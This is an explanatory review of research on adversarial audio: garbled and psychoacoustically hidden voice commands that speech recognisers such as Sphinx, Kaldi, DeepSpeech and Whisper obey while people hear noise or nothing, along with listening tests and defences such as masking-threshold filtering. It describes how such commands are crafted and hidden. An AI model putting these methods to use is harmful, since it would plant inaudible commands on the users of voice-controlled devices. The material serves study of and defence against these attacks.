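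P = ∏ *a*(*sₜ*₋₁, *sₜ*) · *b*(*sₜ*, *xₜ*),

where the product runs over all the frames. Here *a* is the probability of going from one state to the next, or of staying put, and *b* measures how well the features of the frame fit the state. In Sphinx, each *x* consists of 39 numbers: the 13 cepstral coefficients and two further sets that describe how they are changing. The decoder searches for the path with the highest probability and reads the words off it.

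A model like this gives little weight to how long a phoneme lasts. Suppose that in each frame it stays in a state with probability ¾ and leaves with probability ¼, so that an average stay lasts four frames. The probability of staying for exactly *n* frames is then (¾)ⁿ⁻¹ × ¼. This falls with each extra frame, from 25% for one frame to about 11% for four, so the shortest stay is always the most probable, even though the average is longer. The model therefore doesn't penalise a phoneme for passing through its three states in only three frames, and the path gets a high score if each frame fits its state well. Sphinx's actual model is more complicated, but Carlini and colleagues relied on the same property.

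In normal speech, a phoneme lasts for about a dozen frames. Carlini and colleagues aimed for roughly a third of that, and used longer phonemes only where Sphinx failed to recognise the phrase. Their intuition was that people would be much more sensitive to the change than the hidden Markov model, but they did not test this separately from the rest of the attack. The intuition fits what is known about hearing, because listeners rely heavily on the slow rise and fall of a voice's strength, and tripling the speed of speech makes that rise and fall three times as fast.

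The researchers also made the white-box commands from text rather than from a recording of speech. They worked out which states in Sphinx's model the text should pass through, then had a computer search for a sound that fitted those states. The sound didn't have to resemble a voice, as long as the model gave it a high score. The researchers describe the commands as similar to white noise.

An earlier attempt suggests that this freedom and the short phonemes mattered more than the features Sphinx discards. Carlini and colleagues first used their exact knowledge of Sphinx's features to rebuild a recorded command, as in the black-box method but without the guesswork. The results were no better than with the black-box method. If people failed to understand the commands mainly because Sphinx discards information they need, removing exactly what Sphinx discards should have made a noticeable difference.

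When the researchers fed the improved commands to Sphinx as files, it recognised over 90% of the phrases. It failed on the same sounds played through a loudspeaker until they adapted the command to that loudspeaker, which took 32 hours of computing. They then played one command, "Okay Google, take a picture", 100 times from half a metre away in a quiet room, and Sphinx transcribed it correctly 82 times. The 82% therefore measures the reliability of a single recording in favourable conditions, not the success rate across commands.

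People did far worse than with the black-box commands. The researchers judged that one of 377 transcriptions by Mechanical Turk workers had the right meaning, compared with 230 of 310 for normal speech. Three quarters of the transcriptions shared no words with the command. In a separate study, workers heard a clear phrase, then a garbled one, then another clear one. They transcribed the clear phrases with 80% accuracy, but only 24% of the workers tried to transcribe the garbled phrase.

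Carlini and colleagues conclude that most workers "believed our audio was not speech", but the evidence does not quite support this. A worker who hears a burst of hiss between two sentences might leave it out because it doesn't sound like speech, or because it sounds like unintelligible speech.

### Asking listeners to choose

*Can You Hear Me Now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2022) makes a broader version of this objection. To transcribe a command correctly, a listener has to identify nearly all of its words and be confident enough to write them down. Someone who catches one word out of five, or notices the rhythm of a sentence, gets the same mark as someone who hears only static.

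Psychologists have long dealt with this problem by using forced-choice tests, in which people must pick one of the answers offered, even if they feel they are guessing. For example, some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain report seeing nothing when asked what is in front of them, but they can answer correctly when they have to say whether a line is horizontal or vertical.

Lepori and Firestone made new clips with Carlini's own code for the white-box attack, without adapting them to a loudspeaker. First they confirmed that people could not transcribe the clips. Listeners who heard each clip once got 0.6% right, compared with 97% for clear versions of the same phrases. Listeners who could replay the clips got none right, compared with 99.1% for the clear versions. Then they ran five forced-choice experiments, each with 100 different people recruited online. On average, 77%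 of the recruits passed checks on their attention and sound equipment, and the results remained statistically significant when those who failed were included.

The last column of the table is a rough guide to what the scores mean. Suppose a listener knows the answer in a share *k* of the trials and guesses in the rest. Half of the guesses will be right, so the score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, and *k* is twice the score minus one.

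| Task | Score (chance is 50%) | Share known, if the rest are guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of two clips contains English, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% | 41% |
| Say whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2% | 24% |
| Choose the missing last word of a phrase | 67.6% | 35% |
| The same, but with the two words shown only after the clip | 67.8% | 36% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% | 29% |

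The first two experiments used 54 well-known phrases, such as "laughter is the best medicine". Playing a clip backwards keeps its length, loudness and overall mix of frequencies, so listeners could not use these to tell the clips apart. But natural sounds tend to start sharply and fade slowly, and reversed sounds do the opposite. Lepori and Firestone point out that a listener could in principle notice this difference without hearing any speech.

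In the third experiment, therefore, listeners had to understand some of the words. They might hear a garbled "It is no use crying over spilled" and then have to choose between "milk" and "medicine". But someone who saw "medicine" on the screen might think of a proverb that ends with it and replay the clip to listen for that proverb. In the fourth experiment, the two words appeared only after the clip had finished. Listeners scored 69.8% on trials where they did not replay the clip. They chose when to replay, so these may have been the trials they found easiest, but the score is close to the overall 67.8%.

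The fifth experiment used sums such as "six minus two", with two possible answers. Hearing one word helps much less here than in a proverb, but a listener who catches only "minus" can still guess that the smaller answer is more likely. Lepori and Firestone therefore looked separately at the trials in which this strategy would lead to the wrong answer. Listeners still scored 67.8% on these trials, so the strategy does not explain their success.

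The finding also holds for the original sounds. Lepori and Firestone repeated the first experiment with the five clips that Carlini's group had published, and another set of listeners scored 68.9%. A repeat with the new clips gave 63.8%, lower than the first result but still clearly above chance.

### How far the retest goes

The scores were above chance in every experiment but far below what people achieve with clear speech. Lepori and Firestone take the sums as evidence that people can understand essentially every word of a garbled message. The score of 64.6% is what you would expect if listeners solved about three sums in ten and guessed the rest, so some people sometimes understood a whole message.

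The listeners also had help that a person near a targeted phone would not have. In the first experiment, Lepori and Firestone told them that a robot had hidden English messages in half of the clips, so they were paying attention, knew the language and knew there was something to find. The phrases were familiar, so recognising one word could be enough to recall a whole proverb. The third and fourth experiments used the 20 phrases that listeners had most often classified correctly in the second, so those scores apply to the clearer clips. Choosing between two answers on a screen also leaves far fewer possibilities than somebody in a lift would have to consider.

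Lepori and Firestone reply to part of this by pointing out that real commands are familiar too, because they use a small set of words such as "call", "open" and a few digits. A phone's owner also might not need to understand the whole command, because recognising that a strange noise contained speech could be enough to make them check the phone.

Both results can be right because the two groups measured different things. Carlini and colleagues found that an unsuspecting person would almost never understand the command, and Lepori and Firestone's own transcription test confirms this. The forced-choice scores show that the sound still carries information people can use, because changing the question could not have raised the scores above 50% if garbling had removed all of that information.

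People fail to transcribe the clips partly because the cues are poor and partly because nothing prompts them to interpret a hiss as speech. The second problem hardly affects a recogniser such as Sphinx, which searches for the words that best fit its model of English, however the clip sounds to a person. Listeners have a little of the same advantage when they know that a clip may contain English and choose from a short list.

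### Knowing what to listen for

Experiments with sine-wave speech show how large that advantage can be. Speech has a few strong bands of energy called formants, which are resonances of the mouth and throat that shift as the speaker's mouth moves. In *Speech perception without traditional speech cues* (1981), Remez, Rubin and colleagues replaced a spoken sentence with three pure tones that followed its formants. The result sounds like several people whistling at once. It has no harmonic series, no hiss for an "s" and no pop for a "p".

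What people heard depended on what the experimenters asked. According to *Sinewave Synthesis*, an introduction on the website of Philip Rubin, one of the experimenters, listeners asked only to identify the sounds reported things such as "bad electronic music" and "radio interference". Listeners asked to transcribe a "strangely-synthesized sentence" readily reported its words, though nobody had told them what the words were.

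Expecting speech does not always help listeners this much, because the sound must also carry enough speech information. *Hemispheric Asymmetries in Speech Perception* mentions a study in which sixteen young adults correctly identified about 87% of the key words in sine-wave sentences after very little training. But Saldaña, Pisoni and colleagues (1996), whose group included two members of the 1981 team, found that their own sine-wave sentences were relatively hard to understand.

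Hearing the words clearly has a stronger effect. *Modeling perception and behavior in individuals at clinical high risk for psychosis* describes sine-wave speech as often unintelligible at first and easily mistaken for aliens or birdsong, but people understand much of it once they have heard the original recordings. It also reports that people who hallucinate can recognise speech in these sounds without hearing the originals first, which suggests that they have an unusually strong expectation of hearing speech. *Susceptibility to auditory hallucinations is associated with spontaneous but not directed modulation* says that two or three clear example sentences are typically enough to make sine-wave speech comprehensible. This change is quick enough for researchers to use in experiments. *Intelligibility improves perception of timing changes in speech* describes an experiment in which every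 group heard the same sounds but only some received training, so any difference between the groups had to come from what the listeners had learned.

Lepori and Firestone's listeners were in much the same position as the people who transcribed a strange sentence: they expected speech but did not know the words. A bystander would not be expecting speech. People who make garbled commands know every word, so they are poor judges of how a clip sounds to anyone else, and so is an audience that reads the command on a slide before hearing it. Abdullah and colleagues withhold the wording of their sample clips on the web page that accompanies their attack, because the speech becomes understandable as soon as a listener knows the text.

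### Twelve other systems

The 2016 experiments tested two recognisers, Google's and Sphinx. Making the white-box commands required full knowledge of Sphinx, and each command worked only with the loudspeaker the researchers had made it for. In their 2019 study, Abdullah and colleagues looked for a kind of garbling that would work on many systems without knowledge of their internals. They tested ten recognisers, including Google's, Microsoft's and IBM's, and two systems that identify a person by voice.

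Abdullah and colleagues concentrated on the early stages that most recognisers share. Reversing a short piece of sound in time, for example, changes its phases, which recognisers discard, but not its magnitudes. Joining many reversed pieces creates jumps in the wave that sound harsh to people. An attacker can also add a loud tone above about 8,000 Hz, which people hear but the recogniser filters out. Finally, they sped up the speech as far as each recogniser would tolerate.

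For every test phrase, the researchers found a garbled version that the recogniser being tested transcribed correctly, although they could make as many versions as they needed. They produced about 20,000 successful clips in total. Next they chose the most distorted of these for seven of the recognisers and played them through a loudspeaker about 30 cm from a microphone. The recognisers transcribed 35 of 39 clips completely correctly. For one recogniser, all the first choices failed, so the researchers used less distorted clips. The two speaker-identification systems still attributed the garbled clips to the original speakers.

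Discarding the phases cannot fully explain why the recogniser understood the garbled commands. Its frames overlap, so a garbled command must still differ from the original somewhere in the full set of magnitudes. The recogniser presumably understands the command anyway because the mel bands average out many of these differences and it tolerates the rest.

The study's weak point is its evidence about human listeners, because Abdullah and colleagues did not run a listening test. They argue that online listeners differ too much in age, native language, hearing and equipment for a test to be reliable. Instead, they rely on general findings about hearing, such as that people hear discontinuous sounds as noise and that loud high frequencies draw attention away from speech at lower frequencies. Uncontrolled listeners make a measurement less precise, but the garbled "Call 911" shows how wrong experts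 can be about a clip when they skip the measurement. The effect that led Abdullah and colleagues to withhold the wording also suggests that much of the speech survives. The results from twelve systems are therefore good evidence that many recognisers tolerated this kind of distortion, but they don't show how many people would fail to understand it.

A standard voice-activity detector, a program that separates speech from silence and noise, gave a similar result. Abdullah and colleagues ran it on 36 of their garbled clips, and it located the speech in all of them. The clips still have the broad properties that such programs use to detect speech, whatever they sound like to people.

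### Recognisers that keep more of the sound

These experiments no longer reflect current products. Sphinx and the phones of 2016 used, or were thought to use, about 13 cepstral coefficients per frame, whereas Whisper uses 80 mel bands and some newer systems use 128. An 80-band mel spectrogram holds enough information to rebuild intelligible speech. Many text-to-speech systems do this routinely, with one network predicting the spectrogram for a sentence and another turning it into a natural-sounding voice.

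This undermines the original idea of keeping what the recogniser uses and destroying what people need. Suppose an attacker makes a new sound with exactly the same 80-band spectrogram as a spoken command. Adding up neighbouring mel bands gives the strength in the four broad bands that Shannon's listeners used, and a hundred frames a second is fast enough to follow the slow changes that matter for speech. The new sound must therefore have nearly the same four envelopes as the command. It may be hoarse and have no pitch, but people should usually understand it.

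The argument does not apply to sounds that never reach the spectrogram, such as a tone above 8,000 Hz. Such a tone could make a command unpleasant and distract a listener from it, but it would mask the words less effectively, because most speech energy is at much lower frequencies.

A garbled command could still work on an 80-band recogniser if the attacker damaged the spectrogram itself and the network tolerated the damage better than people do. That difference in tolerance would then explain the result much more than the features would. Carlini and colleagues' results already suggested this, since knowing Sphinx's exact features did not help them until they also shortened the phonemes and searched for any sound that suited the hidden Markov model.

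It is unclear whether current networks have similar tolerances, but Abdullah and colleagues' results hint that some do. They tested Mozilla's DeepSpeech, which they describe as a neural network that learned its own features from spectrograms, and it transcribed all 15 garbled clips they played to it through a loudspeaker. But DeepSpeech is much older than Whisper, and nobody measured what people heard in those clips. A network also has no built-in rule that makes the shortest phoneme the most probable. It learns the usual lengths of speech sounds from its training data, so hurried phonemes might be as hard for it to recognise as they are for people, unless it was trained on a lot of very fast speech.

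## Commands hidden beneath louder sounds

A garbled command sounds strange, so a bystander may notice it. An attacker can avoid this by changing an ordinary recording so slightly that people still hear the original words. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, added faint noise to a recording of someone reading a newspaper sentence about the cost of a Disney project. Kaldi, a widely used open-source recogniser, transcribed the result as "I am a space invader coming for you". The researchers also examined the software of an Amazon Echo and found signs that it used Kaldi.

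They shaped the noise to stay close to the speech's masking threshold, which limits what people can hear but not what Kaldi processes.

### What a loud sound covers

A loud sound masks sounds that are close to it in time as well as in frequency. The ear takes up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover from a loud sound, and during that time a listener can miss a faint sound of the same frequency. A loud sound can also hide a faint one that started just before it, though this effect is much weaker.

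*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) outlines how to calculate the threshold from masking in frequency. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping stretches and computes the spectrum of each. It then finds peaks loud enough to hear in a quiet room and stronger than anything else close to them in frequency. Each peak gets a curve that is highest at the peak's frequency and falls away on both sides. Combining these curves with the threshold in quiet gives a limit for every frequency at every moment.

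The calculation requires an assumption about volume, because a sound file does not specify how loudly it will be played. Both groups of researchers set the strongest component of a recording to about 95 dB. The thresholds also describe an average listener, so a person with better hearing may notice a change that was calculated to be hidden.

MP3 compression also relies on masking. An MP3 encoder saves space by storing parts of a recording less precisely, which adds noise, and it uses masking thresholds to decide where people will not hear that noise. People who listen to MP3 files are therefore used to recordings that contain noise they can't hear. Schönherr and colleagues took their thresholds from the MP3 standard. The encoder's noise is a by-product of rounding, but an attacker chooses the noise for its effect on a recogniser.

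Suppose a recording contains a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, which raises the hearing threshold at 1,200 Hz from near 0 dB in a quiet room to 30 dB. A listener could easily hear a 25 dB tone at 1,200 Hz on its own in that room, but not while the louder tone is playing. Whisper's mel bands are only about 40 Hz apart in this range, so the two tones fall in different bands. If the weaker tone's band would otherwise hold 5 dB of background noise, adding the tone raises the band's level by 20 dB, whether or not the louder tone is playing.

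If the weak tone is moved to 1,010 Hz, it is still inaudible, but it shares a band with the loud tone and changes that band's value by less than 0.2 dB. A hidden sound therefore affects the recogniser's input most when it is close enough to a loud sound for the ear to miss it, but far enough away to fall in a nearly empty band. Schönherr's version of Kaldi had even more places where this could happen, because it used the strength of each frequency separately instead of pooling frequencies into mel bands.

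### Why a faint noise can change a whole sentence

The attack works because it makes a great many small changes that all push the network's output in the same direction. A 20 dB change in a few bands would not normally turn one sentence into another.

Imagine a network that scores a sentence by multiplying each sample of the recording by a weight and adding up the results:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

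An attacker may raise or lower each sample by a tiny amount ε. If the attacker raises the samples with positive weights and lowers the rest, every change increases the score, and the total increase is ε(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|). For one second of sound, with 16,000 samples and weights of equal size *w*, the total is 16,000 ε*w*. If the attacker picks the directions at random, the noise is just as loud, but most of the changes cancel out. The typical effect is then the square root of 16,000, or about 126, times ε*w*, so the chosen noise has about 126 times the effect of the random noise.

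Experiments on real recognisers show a similar difference. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) compared a single crafted noise, added to many recordings, with random noise of the same maximum size. At one noise level, the crafted noise spoiled the transcript in 65% of cases, and random noise did so far less often. This difference also explains how a recogniser can cope with café noise, which has no particular relation to the network's weights, and still fail on a crafted noise that people can barely hear.

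A real network is more complicated than a weighted sum, so Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, tested how well that simple picture describes Mozilla's DeepSpeech. They calculated the best direction for every sample and moved all of them that way at once. The target sentence became more likely at first, but the improvement soon stopped, well short of making DeepSpeech transcribe it. A single step like this could cause errors but not produce a chosen sentence. For that, they had to take many small steps and recalculate the directions after each one. The small shifts do add up, but the most effective direction changes along the way, and recalculating it normally requires access to the network's parameters.

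### The first hidden sentences

Carlini and Wagner were the first to make a neural recogniser transcribe almost any recording as almost any sentence. They took 100 short speech recordings, chose ten wrong sentences for each, and added noise that made DeepSpeech produce all 1,000 exactly. On average, the noise's loudest point was 31 dB below the recording's, which they compare with the difference between a quiet room and a person talking.

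The noise had to be about 0.1 dB louder for each extra character in the hidden sentence. Hiding a sentence in classical music required noise at −20 dB, and making DeepSpeech output 50 characters a second, the most it can produce, required −18 dB. Silence was the easiest target, because noise below −45 dB could make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing while somebody was speaking. Carlini and Wagner suggest that this helps explain why longer recordings are easier to alter, since an attacker can suppress the unwanted sounds and keep the useful ones.

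The researchers described the changes as nearly inaudible but did not test this on listeners. The clips worked only when fed to the recogniser as files. Playing them through a loudspeaker and recording them again removed the hidden sentences, as did adding a little random noise to the file. Making clips that survived such noise took about 10 dB more distortion, and surviving MP3 compression took about 15 dB more.

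### How well the threshold hides the change

Carlini and Wagner limited the size of the change at every moment, regardless of what else was playing. Schönherr and colleagues used the masking threshold instead, but found that a strict limit made the attack much harder, so they let the noise exceed the threshold by a set amount. The table gives their results for speech with a fixed amount of computing. The word error rate compares Kaldi's output with the hidden sentence, so a low rate means the attack worked.

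| Allowed excess over the threshold | Word error rate for the hidden sentence | Average excess measured |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold used | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.4% | 5.9 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.7% | 4.7 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

The last value is above 100% because Kaldi often transcribed the original sentence, whose words count as additions. Some noise exceeded the threshold even in that row, partly because changing one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies.

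Schönherr and colleagues report success in up to 98% of cases, which matches their test of 100 speech clips with a 40 dB allowance, where two failed. With more rounds of computing, they could often succeed without any allowance, though 9 of 100 music clips failed in their worst set. But each round added some noise, so a strict limit did not always give the cleanest result.

They then asked 22 non-native English speakers, wearing headphones in a soundproofed room, to transcribe original and altered sentences. The word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions, so the noise made the speech no harder to understand. Nobody recognised the hidden sentence. When the researchers played the added noise on its own, no listener recognised any speech in it. The noise therefore only moves Kaldi's numbers towards those that the command would produce, and does not contain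 a quiet voice speaking it.

In a separate test, listeners compared each altered clip with the original and rated its sound quality. They usually preferred the original, but rated clips made with the masking threshold above those made without it. For one recording of birdsong, many rated the altered versions nearly as high as the original. So people could usually hear that something had changed, but not the command itself.

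Qin and colleagues came closer to an inaudible change. They attacked Lingvo, a neural recogniser from Google, using 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech and a different target sentence for each. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 hidden sentences perfectly, but it got only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings completely right. It did better on the altered clips because the researchers had adjusted each one until Lingvo transcribed the target sentence correctly.

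Eighty people recruited online then listened to a sample of the clips through headphones. Some also heard clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method for the same sentences.

| Question | Unaltered | Qin and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any background noise? (share answering yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of two clips sounds more natural? (share choosing the unaltered one) | 50% expected from guessing | 66% | 82% |
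| Is this clip identical to the unaltered one? (share answering yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

When people heard one clip at a time, Qin's altered recordings seemed hardly noisier than untouched ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some listeners could tell the two apart when they compared them directly. The single-clip test is closest to a real attack, because a bystander would not have the original for comparison.

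### Inaudible, ignored or not understood

A person can hear the change made to a recording and still miss the command hidden in it. They might hear a hiss and blame a bad recording, or hear what seems to be a voice but not make out its words. Researchers need different tests for these cases. Comparing clips side by side shows whether people can hear the change, asking about single clips shows whether they notice it unprompted, and transcription shows whether they understand it. Transcription is the least sensitive test for speech, as Lepori and Firestone found with garbled commands. Neither Schönherr's group nor Qin's asked listeners to choose between two possible hidden sentences.

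*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) separates the cases better than most studies. Its 38 listeners heard ordinary songs and altered clips, and labelled each one normal, noisy or containing background speech. When they listened through a loudspeaker, they labelled 13% of the altered clips normal, 72% noisy and 15% as containing background speech. After a second hearing, they had recognised less than 4% of the commands, or about a quarter of those they had heard as speech. Listeners therefore usually noticed something wrong but rarely understood the command. The test did not measure whether the noise would have made them suspicious in everyday life.

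### Why the usual measures mislead

Many researchers skip listening tests and report a number instead, such as the difference in decibels between the loudest point of the recording and the loudest point of the change made to it. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, checked this measure with 18 listeners. They made noises that caused a small recogniser to mistake one spoken command, such as "yes" or "stop", for another. For all the commands, the average noise was more than 40 dB below the recording. Earlier work had treated anything below −32 dB as acceptable.

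Each listener heard an original clip and an altered one, then a repeat of one of them, and had to say which it was. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The listeners were right 97% of the time for quiet recordings, 92% for medium ones and 56% for loud ones. The change was obvious in most cases, but listeners understood the commands with or without the noise.

Masking explains much of this. A one-second recording of a command contains a short word with near silence before and after it. The word masks the noise, but the noise continues into the silence, where nothing masks it. A measure that compares only the loudest points misses this unmasked noise. When Vadillo and Santana compared average levels outside the word, the noise was less than 20 dB below the background in about half the recordings.

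Their experiment did not use masking thresholds to shape the noise, so it does not show that the thresholds fail. They also added the same noise to every recording of a given word, which made it relatively stronger in the quiet ones. A careful reader of the usual measure would therefore have expected some of the difference. They chose general-purpose noises because noises made for a single recording seemed inaudible in early trials. But an attacker who wants to disrupt live speech cannot tailor the noise to words before they are spoken.

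*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025), a much larger study of altered music, reached a similar conclusion. In the study, 200 volunteers judged 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. The researchers compared the ratings with existing audio measures and concluded that they needed a new measure closer to human judgement.

### From a file to a room

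Playing the sound through a room disrupts the attack because the many small changes made to the sound have to arrive in the right relation to one another. A loudspeaker strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, walls add delayed copies of the sound, and the microphone alters the balance of frequencies again. The small changes no longer all push the network in the same direction. A recogniser can still understand ordinary speech in a room because it was trained on many recordings made in rooms.

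Qin and colleagues tested hidden commands in a computer simulation of 100 rooms. None of their nearly inaudible clips worked, and neither did any of Carlini and Wagner's. They then designed clips to work across many simulated rooms, and over 60% succeeded, but every listener heard noise in them. Reshaping the noise with the masking threshold reduced the success rate to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise, compared with 6% for untouched recordings. Qin and colleagues say that even these clips did not fully work through a real loudspeaker and microphone.

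Other attacks did work over the air, usually with more noise or shorter phrases. According to Qin and colleagues, the method in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) worked very well for phrases of two or three words, but in one case the added noise was louder than the recording. *Imperio* (2019) reports successful attacks on Kaldi in several real rooms, including rooms the attackers knew nothing about and positions where the loudspeaker had no direct path to the microphone. The method can use masking thresholds, which make the noise harder to hear but not necessarily inaudible. Some later attackers disguise the change as room echo instead.

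### Removing what people cannot hear

If a recogniser responds to sounds that people cannot hear, one remedy is to remove those sounds first. Schönherr and colleagues tried a crude version by compressing their altered clips as MP3 files. This distorted the hidden sentence but did not restore the original, probably because Kaldi had not been trained on compressed speech. They predicted that training a recogniser on such speech would move the weakness into the audible part of the sound without removing it.

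In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with a modified version of Kaldi. Their system calculates the masking threshold for each incoming recording and sets everything below it to zero. It also discards frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, where speech carries little information. The researchers then trained the recogniser from scratch on speech filtered in the same way.

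An experiment without any attack supports their explanation of the weakness. Ordinary Kaldi had a word error rate of 5.90% on unfiltered speech but 8.74% when they removed the inaudible parts, so its accuracy had depended on those parts. The retrained system had an error rate of 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech. It had learned to recognise words without details that people cannot hear, and it made about two more errors per thousand words on filtered speech than ordinary Kaldi made on unfiltered speech.

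The older attack, which hid its noise below the threshold, never worked on the new system. Eisenhofer and colleagues then let the attacker know exactly how the filter worked and add any amount of noise. They used 50 recordings and a single target phrase, "send secret financial report". They also strengthened the defence by removing sounds up to a certain margin above the threshold. A negative value in the last column means the added noise was stronger than the recording.

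| System | Successful attacks out of 50 | Recording relative to added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, noise hidden by masking | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, no attempt to hide the noise | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Filter at the threshold | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filter with a 6 dB margin | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Filter with a 9 dB margin | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Filter with a 12 dB margin | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Filter with a 14 dB margin | 0 | no successful attack |

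When set exactly at the threshold, the filter stopped none of the attacks, and the attacker needed only 2.4 dB more noise than in an attack on ordinary Kaldi that made no attempt to hide the noise. The added noise had to be audible, but a sound just above the threshold is barely so. Most of the protection comes from the margin above the threshold, which also removes sounds that people can hear. With a 14 dB margin, the word error rate on normal speech was 7.83%, about two more errors per hundred words than with ordinary Kaldi.

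The paper's main claim is that the defence forces an attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. That figure is the difference between the first row and the 12 dB row, where the average covers only the two attacks that succeeded. The result is better evidence that attacks became rare at that margin than of how noisy a typical successful attack would be.

The filter helped less when the attacker started from music. At the threshold, all 50 attacks succeeded, with the noise 26 dB below the music. Eisenhofer and colleagues caution that their noise measure gives high values for music because music varies so much in volume, and they say these clips sound about as distorted as the other clips. With a 12 dB margin, only three of the 50 attacks succeeded.

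For the listening test, 355 people recruited online rated the sound quality of several versions of each clip. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that listeners could easily tell the attacks on the filtered system from ordinary recordings. For speech, the version people heard explained 82% of the variation in their ratings, but each set included the untouched original and a deliberately spoiled copy, which must account for some of that figure.

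The defence also makes the noise audible without making the command intelligible. Someone near a targeted device might hear a burst of distortion but would not know that it contained a command, and if the device were alone in the room, nobody would hear it. Eisenhofer and colleagues say they have taken only a first step towards a recogniser that can be fooled only when a person would also hear the target sentence. They tested one recogniser on newspaper sentences read aloud, which they fed to it as audio files. They suggest that a smaller margin might be enough when the clips are played through the air, because this makes the attack harder, but they did not test it.

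### Recognisers in 2025 and 2026

Since these experiments, broader training has made recognisers more reliable on ordinary speech, but they can still be fooled by noise designed to mislead them. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), drawing on earlier tests, describes Whisper as still highly vulnerable to adversarial examples. Training on many noisy recordings teaches a network to tolerate the noises in those recordings, which are unlikely to include one calculated from the network's own parameters.

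Whisper stops transcribing when its decoder produces a token that marks the end of the text. Researchers found that an attacker can use a short sound to make Whisper produce this token too soon, whatever the speaker goes on to say. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) later tested how robust such attacks are and explored ways to make them less noticeable. Carlini and Wagner had already found that silence was the easiest target for attacks on DeepSpeech, and in Whisper a single wrong token can be enough to produce an empty transcript.

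Masked noise can also change what people hear if a neural network processes the sound first. Speech enhancement systems remove noise from calls and recordings, and the newer ones partly regenerate the voice. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, added noise masked by the original speech and found that some of these systems then produced speech with an entirely different meaning, so a listener on a call would clearly hear the wrong sentence. Diffusion models build up their output from random noise over many steps. They resisted the attack when they used new random numbers at each step, because an attacker cannot calculate the effect of numbers that have not yet been generated.

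*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) proposes adding random noise to protect models that listen and talk at the same time. The noise is shaped by the same masking threshold that limits the attacker, so it is strongest where an attacker can hide the largest change. This could help, because a little random noise was enough to destroy the sentences that Carlini and Wagner had hidden. But they also made clips that survived such noise by adding about 10 dB of distortion, so an attacker who expects the defence may still succeed with a louder change.

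The paper assumes that an attacker could deliver the hidden sound as a file or through the air. Delivery through the air is much less certain for current models. The room experiments described here used Kaldi, DeepSpeech and Lingvo, so their results don't show how often a nearly inaudible command would get through a real room to a recogniser built in 2025 or 2026.

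## Sounds that a neural network treats as speech and people hear as noise

Hidden commands work because a recogniser's neural network responds to changes that people can't hear. A network can also have the opposite fault, responding in the same way to two sounds that people find completely different, such as a spoken word and a hiss. The garbled commands of 2016 gave some evidence of this fault. But those experiments tested whole systems, so they could not show how much of the fault came from the hand-built features and how much from the model that turned the features into words.

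*Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to examine a neural network by synthesising sounds and images that produce nearly the same activity as natural ones at a chosen stage of the network. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) extended the method and used it to find the stage at which networks and people begin to differ. Josh McDermott, who wrote the handbook chapter on hearing described earlier, co-wrote both papers.

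### Matching one stage of a network

The word "metamer" comes from research on colour. A screen can mix red and green light into a yellow that looks the same as the light of a pure yellow lamp. The two lights contain different wavelengths but produce the same response in the eye's colour-sensitive cells, so pairs like this show what information about light the eye discards.

A model metamer does the same for a network. Feather and colleagues fed a speech recording into a network and noted the activity of every unit at one stage. Call this list of numbers *A*. They then fed in random noise, which produced a different list, *A*′, and altered the noise in thousands of small steps to reduce the mismatch

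‖*A* − *A*′‖ / ‖*A*‖.

The double bars stand for the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If *A* is (3, 4) and *A*′ is (3, 5), the mismatch is 1/5, or 0.2. A perfect match would give 0. Nothing else constrained the sound, so it didn't have to resemble a voice or match the recording at any earlier stage.

The network's activity for a metamer never exactly matches its activity for the recording, so every metamer had to pass two checks. First, the two patterns of activity had to be much closer than chance would explain, judging by a million random pairs of sounds. Second, the network had to assign the metamer and the recording the same word, because a later stage could magnify a small difference in activity.

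### Why a lost difference cannot return

In the networks that Feather and colleagues tested, each stage works only with what earlier stages pass on. If one stage adds two numbers and passes on only the total, the inputs (3, 5) and (1, 7) both give 8, and no later stage can recover which pair it came from. An invariance is a change in the input that leaves the response the same, and a network can gain invariances from one stage to the next but never lose them. Some networks have shortcuts that carry numbers past several stages, which would break this rule, so the researchers matched only stages where all the routes had rejoined.

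A recogniser needs some invariances, such as giving the same answer for "about" whether a man or a child says it, quickly or slowly. The metamer test checks whether the network ignores only differences that people also ignore when they identify a word. If it does, any sound that matches a recording of "about" at some stage of the network should also sound like "about" to a person. If people can't recognise the word, the network must be ignoring a difference that matters to them.

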